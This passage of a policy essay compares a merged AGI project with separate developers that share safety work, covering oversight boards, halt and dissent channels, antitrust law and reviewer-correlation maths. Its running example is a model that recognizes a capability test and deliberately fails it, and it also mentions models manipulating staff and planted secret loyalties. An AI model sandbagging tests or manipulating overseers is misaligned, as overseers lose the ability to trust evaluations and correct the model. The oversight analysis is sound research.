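She would also give each line of safety research its own team, because nobody yet knows which will succeed. This would partly replace the different approaches that separate companies take. The teams would meet regularly to discuss results, and they could merge if one direction looked especially promising. These are sensible ways to run a research group, but they would tend to make the teams think alike. A project that wanted its teams to catch each other's errors might have to keep some of them apart, or even have them compete, as the US nuclear weapons program did with two laboratories.

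The civilian board would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or reject training at each new scale, and to decide which research tasks a finished model may do. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows much of the design from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts to that board, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but may reject them, whereas the AGI project would have to obey its board.

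She suggests looking for board members at METR, the research group Redwood Research and the government's testing institute, partly because the project might have absorbed most of the companies' staff. Outside evaluators now learn about frontier models by working with several developers. A few years after a merger, their knowledge would be out of date unless the project kept giving them access.

The auditors would check whether staff were following the safety rules and whether the rules worked. Federal agencies already have inspectors general, who can demand records and hear from whistleblowers, but these inspectors are unlikely to have the necessary AI expertise, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project.

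The risk-monitoring team would only estimate, at each major stage, the probability of a catastrophe if the project went on to the next one. Other people would decide whether to go on. A separate team has less reason to read an ambiguous result as safe than a manager who wants to train the next model. In 1983 the National Research Council also urged federal agencies to distinguish assessing risks from managing them, but it did not recommend separate staffs, because they might communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify a separate team. She concedes that nobody has a well-established way to forecast AI catastrophes, so even an independent team could be badly wrong.

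### One complaint, from the engineer to the president

Suppose a new model does badly on a test of hacking skill, and the leader of the testing team concludes the model is harmless. An engineer on the team thinks it recognized the test and failed on purpose, but the next stage of training starts that evening.

If an engineer believes the danger is extreme and imminent, she can call for an immediate halt, however junior she is. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can stop it. The engineer's request goes to a single point of contact, a role senior staff might take in turns. Whoever holds the role stays away from the model while doing so, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The team leader has no say at this stage, but a point of contact who feared the project's director might hesitate to act on the request.

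The halt then needs support from increasingly senior people. The engineer might have an hour to justify it to the auditors and risk monitors. If they found the threat credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch would hear about it within several more hours. Any pause longer than an hour would need senior approval, so if the director had to approve it, training could resume before the board knew about the dispute. The board would have the final say only over disputes that nobody had settled lower down.

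An emergency channel could get a warning past the director. Hastings-Woodhouse models it on CRITIC, a US system for sending urgent intelligence to top officials, which cut delivery times from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The National Security Agency could send the engineer's warning to the president and the relevant teams at the same time, so no manager in the project could hold it back.

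A misread test will often seem less urgent than that. The engineer could then use a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors. The channel would have to resolve her complaint, whereas some agencies' channels only make sure that leaders hear complaints. A three-person panel, probably auditors from outside her chain of command, would examine the evidence and decide. She could appeal if she lost. A surrogate could argue her case so that she stayed anonymous, since fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels. But if only four people had seen the test result, her team leader could probably guess who had complained.

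Her doubts could also come up when the project wanted to start a new stage. The board would vote before and after pre-training (the first and most expensive stage of training), before anyone used the model inside the project, and before the model got access to new systems or data. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. The team leader would probably help write that case and could leave out the engineer's objection. The board might still learn of it from the auditors or risk monitors if she had told them.

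So the engineer's team leader could slow her down but would find it hard to silence her. The president could silence her much more easily, because the director, the inspector general and the official who hears about the halt would all work for the president, who would also choose the board. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and could audit the project, but Hastings-Woodhouse doubts it has the expertise to test the safety work. The project's internal bodies would see far more than a rival company or outside evaluator sees now. They would be independent of the engineer's managers, but much less so of a president who badly wanted the project to succeed.

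She could also become a whistleblower. Federal law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how dangerous AI is. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending protection to people who reasonably believe a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Congress would have to change the law to do this.

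### One base model, several companies

Merging only part of the work could also keep some of the checks. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that a single project could do all the pre-training and safety testing, then share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access.

Davidson gave more detail in the discussion under the Forethought note. The central project could only pre-train models, assess catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those two jobs required, including training AI systems to help with the research. More than five companies would fine-tune the models (train them further for particular purposes), build products and check that each product was safe for its intended use. His main aim was to limit the project's power by keeping it from charging the public monopoly prices or spending its profits on lobbying. The project would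 also have no domestic competitor in pre-training to race against. He admitted that more work was needed to find out whether such limits would hold.

Under this arrangement, several companies would still employ people who know how to train and test advanced models. Those companies would still have rivals to criticize, and customers and outside researchers would still have alternatives.

But every company would start from the same base model. Suppose the model had learned during pre-training to recognize tests and behave better in them. Fine-tuning might remove the habit at one company and only hide it at another. If all the companies saw the same slightly odd behavior, they might take it for a normal feature of advanced models, because no one would have a model with a different origin to compare theirs with. Engineers call it a common cause failure when one shared fault makes supposedly separate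 safeguards fail together. A secret loyalty planted during pre-training could reach every company in the same way.

On the other hand, five companies examining one base model would probably find more of its faults than the project would alone, and each repair would help them all. But a company that exposed a fault would gain no advantage over rivals who used the same model, and it would embarrass its only supplier. The project could also withhold its best model from the companies, so that only its own staff tested it.

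### Whether the checks would last

Davidson and Hadshar object that leaders could easily drop designed checks. They ask what would stop a central project from ignoring the checks once it had become enormously powerful, and they had seen no plan that seemed nearly robust enough. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote later but does not fully answer them, because her paper mostly leaves out the concentration of power.

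Her rules would also be tempting to drop, because following them would probably require a pause, perhaps a long one. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so the project would have to wait until someone could. If its leaders believed China was catching up, they might replace the supermajority with a simple majority or skip one of the votes. Competition between developers can also weaken safeguards. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project would at least have no domestic rival to use as an excuse for doing this.

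An obvious answer to the objection is to put the checks into law, as she proposes for the board. How oversight bodies have behaved in practice matters more than a statute's wording, but such a statute would now face a legal problem too. In June 2026, nine months after her paper appeared, the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may dismiss at will officials who exercise executive power. The Court struck down a rule that let presidents remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A board that decides whether a government project may train a model would very likely be exercising executive power, so the president could fire members who voted no, even if Congress made the board's votes binding.

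The Court noted that some offices carry no executive power, so Congress might be able to protect a board that only investigated and reported, but such a board couldn't stop a training run. The Court also left open whether the Federal Reserve is an exception. In a separate ruling that day, it found that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve official argue her case when Trump fired her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). But that ruling was narrow, and the Court ties the possible exception to the history of the country's early national banks, a tradition to which an AI safety board would hardly belong.

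A carefully written law could still make it less useful for a president to fire board members. Suppose two members of a five-member board object to a training run. If the law counted only the votes of serving members, the president could fire those two and win approval from the other three. If it required four votes even when seats were vacant, the president would first need the Senate to confirm a replacement. Congress could repeal that rule, but it would probably have to do so in public.

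Foreign partners with a vote would be harder to remove. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, would still need at least five other founders to agree. Amending the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could not lawfully abolish its partners' veto alone.

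The plan would also give the partners some physical control. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. If it proved technically possible, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and nobody could use the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed. Together with the founders' kill switches, this would make it difficult for a president to abandon the treaty and keep using the same models.

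Intelsat, an international organization that built a global satellite communications network, is a precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts that member states governed it, with votes based on how much they used the system, while a company set up by the US government managed it for the first 15 years. The United States would give up far more by sharing control of AGI. Forethought suggests that US allies could offer to share the cost or, if necessary, threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment.

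Foreign votes seem a better answer to the objection than a statute alone, because no American leader could cancel them without resistance. However, the listed major decisions include deploying a model and releasing its weights but not starting a training run, so the United States could apparently approve a run alone as long as it followed a safety policy the members had already agreed on. The partners would also need their own experts. Britain has its AI Security Institute, but a country without a similar body might have to accept the American account of a test. Unless the treaty required the auditors and risk monitors to send their reports directly to each founder, the partners could be voting on the director's version of the result that the engineer disputed.

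## The case for separate developers that share their safety work

If researchers at two rival companies each found that their model behaves better when it detects a test, the companies could let them compare training histories without merging. Each team would keep its own employer, so neither would need the other's approval to publish a different explanation.

Companies can cooperate in ways that range from publishing a method to jointly limiting how fast they develop new models. Closer cooperation lets them pool more of what a merger would, but it exposes more commercial secrets, and an agreement on pace may break US competition law.

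### From published methods to joint research

Publishing is the easiest place to start. Either company could publish its method for detecting the behavior while keeping its model, training data and less flattering results private. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition helps good practices spread. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and he says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He may overrate his own company's influence, but a single project would have no domestic rival to lose recruits to, so it wouldn't face this pressure.

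AI companies publish less than they used to. In 2020, OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want companies to publish such details again. They think most frontier developers in the United States and China already know the general technical facts these papers would contain. If they are right, publishing would do the companies little harm and would mainly help outsiders.

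Reporting incidents and vulnerabilities is harder, because a company has to tell its rivals about its own failures. The main channel for this is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. In testimony to Congress its director, Meserole (2026), named six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them. In March 2025 the members agreed to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* and its *Progress Update*:

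- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and who might be behind them;
- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or the ability to act without human direction.

Nothing on this list requires a company to hand over its models, training methods or product plans. The Forum says members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Outsiders can't check how much they exchange or how quickly, since the full agreement is not public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*. Sharing is also voluntary, so a company can keep quiet about an embarrassing failure. None of the three categories plainly covers a safety test that measured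 the wrong thing, although rivals using a similar test would need to know about the mistake.

Congress could require some reporting. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. It would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, including one involving a model they used only internally. The government could then warn the other developers without naming the company.

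Developers can also share tests and the tools for running them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects joint testing to reveal problems that a single company would miss. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025 by testing each other's public models. Under this arrangement, companies would share methods and results but would still train and release models separately.

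Government institutes can test several companies' models without the companies showing each other anything, and a tester who has found a fault in one company's model knows to look for it in the next. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release. By July 2026 the American institute had completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter post by aicentral that criticizes cooperation between the companies.

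Papers and test results leave out most failed experiments. To learn about those, a company could send a safety researcher to work at a rival for a few months. She could read training records there and talk to the people who ran the experiments. The host would keep control of its models and decide when to release them. But she would also learn how the host makes its models more capable, and she would take that knowledge back to her employer.

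Embedded evaluators don't work for a competitor of the company they evaluate. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators since September. If one organization placed evaluators in several companies, they might notice that two models had developed the same unusual behavior, though confidentiality agreements could stop them from telling either company about the other.

Joint research could give specialists from several companies a model they could all examine fully. The Frontier Model Forum already has a fund for independent safety research, and Felstead suggests that companies could also share computing power and build models together for safety testing. The companies would keep their commercial models separate. The shared model would greatly help researchers who can't look inside a rival's model, provided it was advanced enough to have the same faults as the commercial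 ones.

A joint laboratory would save much less computing power than a merger could. In the earlier example, merging five developers raised the computing power left after training from 200 units to 440. If the companies stayed separate and each gave the laboratory 5 of its remaining 40 units, the laboratory would have 25. Sharing can recover much of the knowledge that supporters of a merger want to pool, but it does little to reduce duplicated capability work.

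### Agreed limits on pace

Separate companies could also agree to slow down together. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules. Anthropic expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

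On September 12, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, gives an example of what the companies might agree to. A model that could exploit software flaws on its own at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer took it further. The companies might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. They would still choose their own research methods, products and prices.

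A company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma because every developer might prefer that they all slow down, yet each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. In 2023, an open letter asked all laboratories to pause for six months, and none did. Amodei wants embedded evaluators partly so that companies can verify each other's promises. With reliable verification, five companies could coordinate a halt almost as well as the single merged project that supporters want, though any of them could still withdraw.

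Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's proposal the same day. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Two weeks later, the companies that signed the White House accord promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. By November Amodei was asking Congress for speed limits that would stop AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, which suggests the companies had not managed to set such limits among themselves.

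In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. If every company observed the same limit, the leader might find it easier to stay ahead. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Both objections would be stronger if those companies merged.

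### Which agreements antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors as illegal "per se", which means that they don't consider the reasons for them. AI companies could make such an agreement with good intentions. Drawing on Felstead's examples, they might:

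- restrict output, by agreeing to delay their next models;
- fix prices, by agreeing not to sell their safest models below a certain price so that they could afford more safety research;
- divide the market, by agreeing that one company would serve businesses and the other consumers.

Competitors can also get into legal trouble for exchanging release dates, planned prices or other sensitive information, because this can help them coordinate without an explicit agreement.

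Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". They consider an agreement's purpose and effects, and whether it helps competition more than it harms it. Suppose OpenAI and Google together developed a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. They would still compete on price, quality and release dates, and customers might get better products, so a court would probably allow the collaboration. If they also agreed that neither would release a model until both had passed, the court might treat that as a restriction on output.

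Safety may not be an acceptable defense even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the Supreme Court refused to treat competition itself as a danger. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks judges might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation.

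How a pause works affects its legality. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stop work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, since there is then no agreement, but considerable risk if the companies sign a contract with one another. If each company signed separately with the same auditor, the companies would have a better defense, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's products. The companies could safely obey a statute that ordered them to pause. Felstead notes that commitments, notifications and penalties make a pause more effective but also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

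The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. Courts must judge a contract for a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the government and later lose a lawsuit, they can limit what they pay to the actual damage instead of the usual three times that amount. Felstead thinks shared testing methods and technical benchmarks would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of products, so it may not protect a pause. Cooperation without a contract may not qualify either.

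Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department generally says whether it intends to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who was running the department's Antitrust Division in the autumn, said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A favorable letter would reassure the companies, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

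On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the complaint relies on Amodei's call for coordination and other executives' public support for it. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove their case, because executives can publicly support an idea without agreeing to carry it out. Even so, the lawsuit gives executives a reason to be more careful about discussing a slowdown.

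There has been no federal guidance on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines. The old guidelines generally protected joint research if at least three other independent efforts could substitute for it. The United States has five frontier developers, so a partnership of two might have qualified, but one that included all five could not have.

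The agencies asked for advice on new guidelines in February 2026. In response, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* called for explicit protection for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, while the American Antitrust Institute wanted no protected zones. According to aicentral, the agencies had not issued replacement guidelines by July.

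Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Lehane saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety, and Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said the law already permits legitimate safety work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of a group of antitrust experts asked in November opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help.

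Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a limited exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to steal models. This exemption would help with incident reports but would not obviously cover a slowdown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would allow a slowdown.

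Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to agreements to limit the pace of development, but a fairly small one to the other kinds of sharing. It is also a weak reason to prefer a merger, because the Clayton Act prohibits anticompetitive mergers and a merger of every frontier developer would be hard to defend. If Congress were willing to require a merger by law, it could instead require separate companies to pause at set thresholds.

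### What reactor operators did after Three Mile Island

The owners of American nuclear reactors have checked one another's plants for more than four decades. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but realized their mistake in time. In March 1979 a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had passed on the lesson from Davis-Besse to the operators there. They made the same mistake, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

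The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. It sends a team, including experienced people on loan from other operators, to each plant about every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching staff at work, checking records and questioning managers, and the institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It also collects reports of faults and near misses and circulates the lessons to every operator.

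The institute can't close a plant, so it relies on pressure from executives and insurers. Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* describes meetings where chief executives learned how their colleagues' plants had scored. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Executives had good reason to care about other companies' plants, since another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all the plants.

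That pressure was not always enough. The institute had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before federal regulators shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the plant's owner a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. A similar body for AI would have more influence if a regulator could stop a developer that ignored the body's advice, but no US regulator clearly has that power today.

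Reactors have performed much better since the institute began its work. They produced less than 60 percent of their potential output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s, and unplanned automatic shutdowns became much rarer. But regulators also tightened their rules after the accident, and the deregulation of electricity markets gave many owners stronger reasons to keep plants running, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the institute. The institute also missed some serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant discovered corrosion that neither the institute's inspectors nor the government's had caught. Leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

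The institute keeps its plant reports and ratings confidential so that operators will speak candidly. Critics object that people who live near a plant can't find out what the inspectors thought of it. A Public Citizen project sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for copies of the institute's reports, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them. A similar arrangement for AI would help developers find each other's mistakes, but academics and the public would have to trust the developers without seeing the findings.

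AI developers would also have more to lose by being candid. For most of the institute's early history, its members sold electricity in separate regions, so one member could explain a maintenance problem to another without the risk of losing customers to it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell similar products to the same customers.

### Free riders, secrets and shared faults

If one company pays for safety research and publishes it, its rivals can use the results and spend their own money on more capable models. xAI could benefit from Forum members' published research without sharing any of its own. A body that shared its best findings only with contributors would discourage this, but would also leave the least cautious developer without methods that might prevent a disaster. A merged project wouldn't have to make this choice about its own staff.

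Safety findings can also reveal commercial secrets. To explain why a model learned to recognize tests, a company might have to describe training methods that competitors could use. Felstead points out that a company given access to a rival's unreleased model might also infer the rival's plans. Private channels would not help independent academics, but the commenter on the Forum suggested that they could help laboratories share sensitive research, because company lawyers may be more willing to share it with other laboratories than with the public.

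Some safety findings are dangerous to share. If a company discovers that its model can help design a pathogen, other developers need to hear quickly so that they can test their own models, but the details would also be useful to a terrorist, and each company that receives them is another place they could leak from. Security staff and lawyers could easily spend weeks deciding what to send while the other companies keep selling models with the same capability. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections for sharing information.

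Sharing safety tests could make separate developers less useful as checks on one another. If they all relied on the same test, they would all miss the same problems. Developers can also share faults through common suppliers, but in this case their cooperation on safety would have spread the fault. They could reduce the risk by keeping some of their own tests and comparing results on the same model. If two developers' tests gave conflicting results on whether the model was safe, both would know that at least one of the tests was unreliable.

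## How the number of developers changes the chance of an undetected failure

Two developers can test the same unsafe model in different ways and still both pass it. A merger would leave fewer reviewers to catch such flaws, but also fewer models that might have them. Simple arithmetic helps compare these effects.

### Two reviewers and one flaw

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and two reviewers examine it. Let *p* be the probability that each reviewer misses the flaw, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, learning that one reviewer missed the flaw gives no reason to think the other did. If *r* is 1, they always miss the same flaws. The probability that both miss it is:

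*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

Two independent reviewers would both miss the flaw with probability *p*². The rest of the formula is the covariance, which measures how much more often both miss it than they would if they were independent.

If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of flaws, the share that both miss is 4 percent when the correlation between their misses (*r*) is 0, 12 percent when *r* is 0.5, and 20 percent when *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first missed. The correlation can also be negative. At −0.25, the reviewers never miss the same flaw, even though each still misses 20 percent of flaws.

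### Why reviewers who never meet miss the same flaws

Engineers who needed very reliable software, such as for flight control, sometimes had several teams write the same program separately, then chose each answer by a vote among the versions. Many hoped that if the teams did not communicate, their programs would fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this was unlikely because some inputs are hard for everyone. For example, a flight program, whoever wrote it, is more likely to go wrong during a landing in violent wind than in level flight through calm air.

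For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be its difficulty, the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on it. Two separately written programs both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Since nobody knows which input will come next, the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ(*x*)² across all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. This average equals:

*p*² + Var(θ)

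Here *p* is the average difficulty, and Var(θ) is the variance of difficulty across inputs. Unless every input is equally hard, this variance is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. If one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

Separately written programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five inputs and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails 0.58 percent of the time. If two programs failed independently at that rate, both would fail together about 0.003 percent of the time. In the example, two separately written programs fail together 0.37 percent of the time, over a hundred times as often.

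The same reasoning applies to people looking for flaws in an AI model. Suppose a third of flaws are hard to find, and each reviewer misses 60 percent of the hard ones and none of the rest. Each reviewer then misses 20 percent of all flaws, and two reviewers both miss 12 percent, so their misses have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would be the same even if the reviewers had no contact with each other.

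Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how a whole group of programs fails. A second example shows why. Suppose instead that one flaw in nine is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer misses 10 percent of the others. One reviewer still misses 20 percent and two still miss 12 percent, but adding more reviewers has a very different effect:

| Number of reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if a third are hard | Flaws all of them miss, if one in nine is invisible |
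|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11.1% |

Keeping several developers could be very valuable if flaws in AI models are merely hard to find. But if no one can find some of them with current methods, the third and fourth developers add almost nothing. Measurements of how often different AI models make the same mistakes offer some evidence about which is the case, but a correlation between pairs of models would not be enough to tell.

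These figures also assume that people act on a warning from any one reviewer. Eckhardt and Lee instead studied software versions that decided by majority vote. On an input that most versions get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong result more likely. If each reviewer has a 60 percent chance of missing a flaw and their misses are otherwise independent, three reviewers who decide by majority will miss it 65 percent of the time. If a warning from any one of them is enough, they will miss it only 22 percent of the time. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board would need a supermajority to approve training, so a minority that spotted a flaw could block approval.

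### Reviewers who use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team worked in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that deliberately used different methods, so that what was hard for one team might be easy for another. If methods A and B fail with average probabilities *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub>, the probability that both fail is:

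*p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two methods are less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent. Littlewood extends the result to backup hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

An experiment on railway signalling software gives an idea of the size of the benefit. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used results from 63 computer science students who looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated programs. The researchers had trained 27 of them to read the code and 36 to test how the program behaved. On average a code reader missed 42.6 percent of the faults and a tester missed 48.3 percent. From these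 individual results, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs would miss:

- two code readers, 24.4 percent;
- two testers, 30.6 percent;
- one of each, 18.9 percent.

If the two methods had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6 percent of the faults. It missed fewer because some faults were much easier for one group to find. For example, 94 percent of the testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of the code readers missed.

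The mixed pair did better than independence would predict on only one of the two programs, and very slightly worse on the other. It still beat two people using the same method on both. But when Littlewood and colleagues recalculated for a program with more faults of a kind that testers were good at finding, two testers did marginally better than a mixed pair. Students looking for planted faults are also very different from specialists looking for a model's hidden intentions.

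So a rival developer is most useful when it uses a different method, as the company in the earlier example did when it examined the activity inside its model instead of reading the model's notes. But separate companies might all settle on the same method. And in their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming, without measurement, that different methods will do better than independent ones in a real system.

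### More systems, more chances of disaster

The number of developers also affects how many systems could go wrong. Let *q* be the probability that any one system causes a disaster, and let *n* be the number of systems. If their risks are independent, all of them avoid disaster with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one disaster is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Four systems with a 4 percent risk each give a total risk of about 15 percent.

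A supporter of centralization used this reasoning in a reply to Davidson and Hadshar's Forethought note, comparing AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Each project is another draw, so extra projects add risk even if nobody is racing. The supporter wanted one project to inspect each system carefully, use any safe one for alignment research, and build another only when it was confident that the next would also be safe.

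The argument depends on whether safe systems could protect people from a dangerous one. The supporter thought they mostly couldn't, because attacking is easier than defending, so building a safe system three months before someone else built a dangerous one would not help much. The opponent replied that one responsible developer might make the others safer by sharing a solution to alignment, or by producing such strong evidence of danger that everyone took more care.

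Suppose five projects each had an independent 40 percent chance of solving alignment. The chance of a good outcome would be 92 percent if one success were enough, but 1 percent if all five had to succeed. A single project with the same ability would have a 40 percent chance in either case. The person defending multiple projects conceded that one success might no longer be enough once AI was superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending the world. The urn argument is therefore strongest for the most powerful systems, which a merged project would be trying to build.

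Economic models also differ on whether each developer adds a separate risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone beyond a safety threshold. A second firm that stays behind adds no risk of its own, though it may affect how fast the leader goes. For some levels of danger, the same two firms could settle into a race or into a pattern where the leader pauses until its rival or safety research catches up.

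Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that a catastrophe could start at any laboratory and would destroy the value of them all. In the cases Gan calculates, if each laboratory brings the same danger, total risk rises with the number of laboratories, even though each one may slow down somewhat.

Racing can matter more than the number of systems. Gan models the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing laboratories finish this period in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, whereas a common limit on capability research would extend it to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Separate companies could also follow a common limit, so the model supports an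 agreement on pace at least as well as it supports a merger.

### Weighing reviewers against extra systems

A simple hypothetical model can combine the two effects. Suppose each system has a 4 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw that its builders miss. With four developers, each system's outside reviewers, who include the other three developers, miss a share *s* of those flaws. With one project, no outsider reviews the system. Assume also that flaws in different systems are independent and that any flaw everyone misses causes a disaster.

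Each reviewed system then has a risk of 0.04 × *s*, and the risk from all four is:

1 − (1 − 0.04 × *s*)⁴

| Share of flaws outsiders miss (*s*) | Risk from four reviewed systems | Risk from one unreviewed system |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 3.9% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 4% |

Four reviewed systems are safer only if *s* is below about one quarter, so outsiders have to catch more than three quarters of the flaws the builders missed. When risks are small, the threshold for *n* developers is about 1/*n*, so with five developers, outsiders would have to catch more than four fifths.

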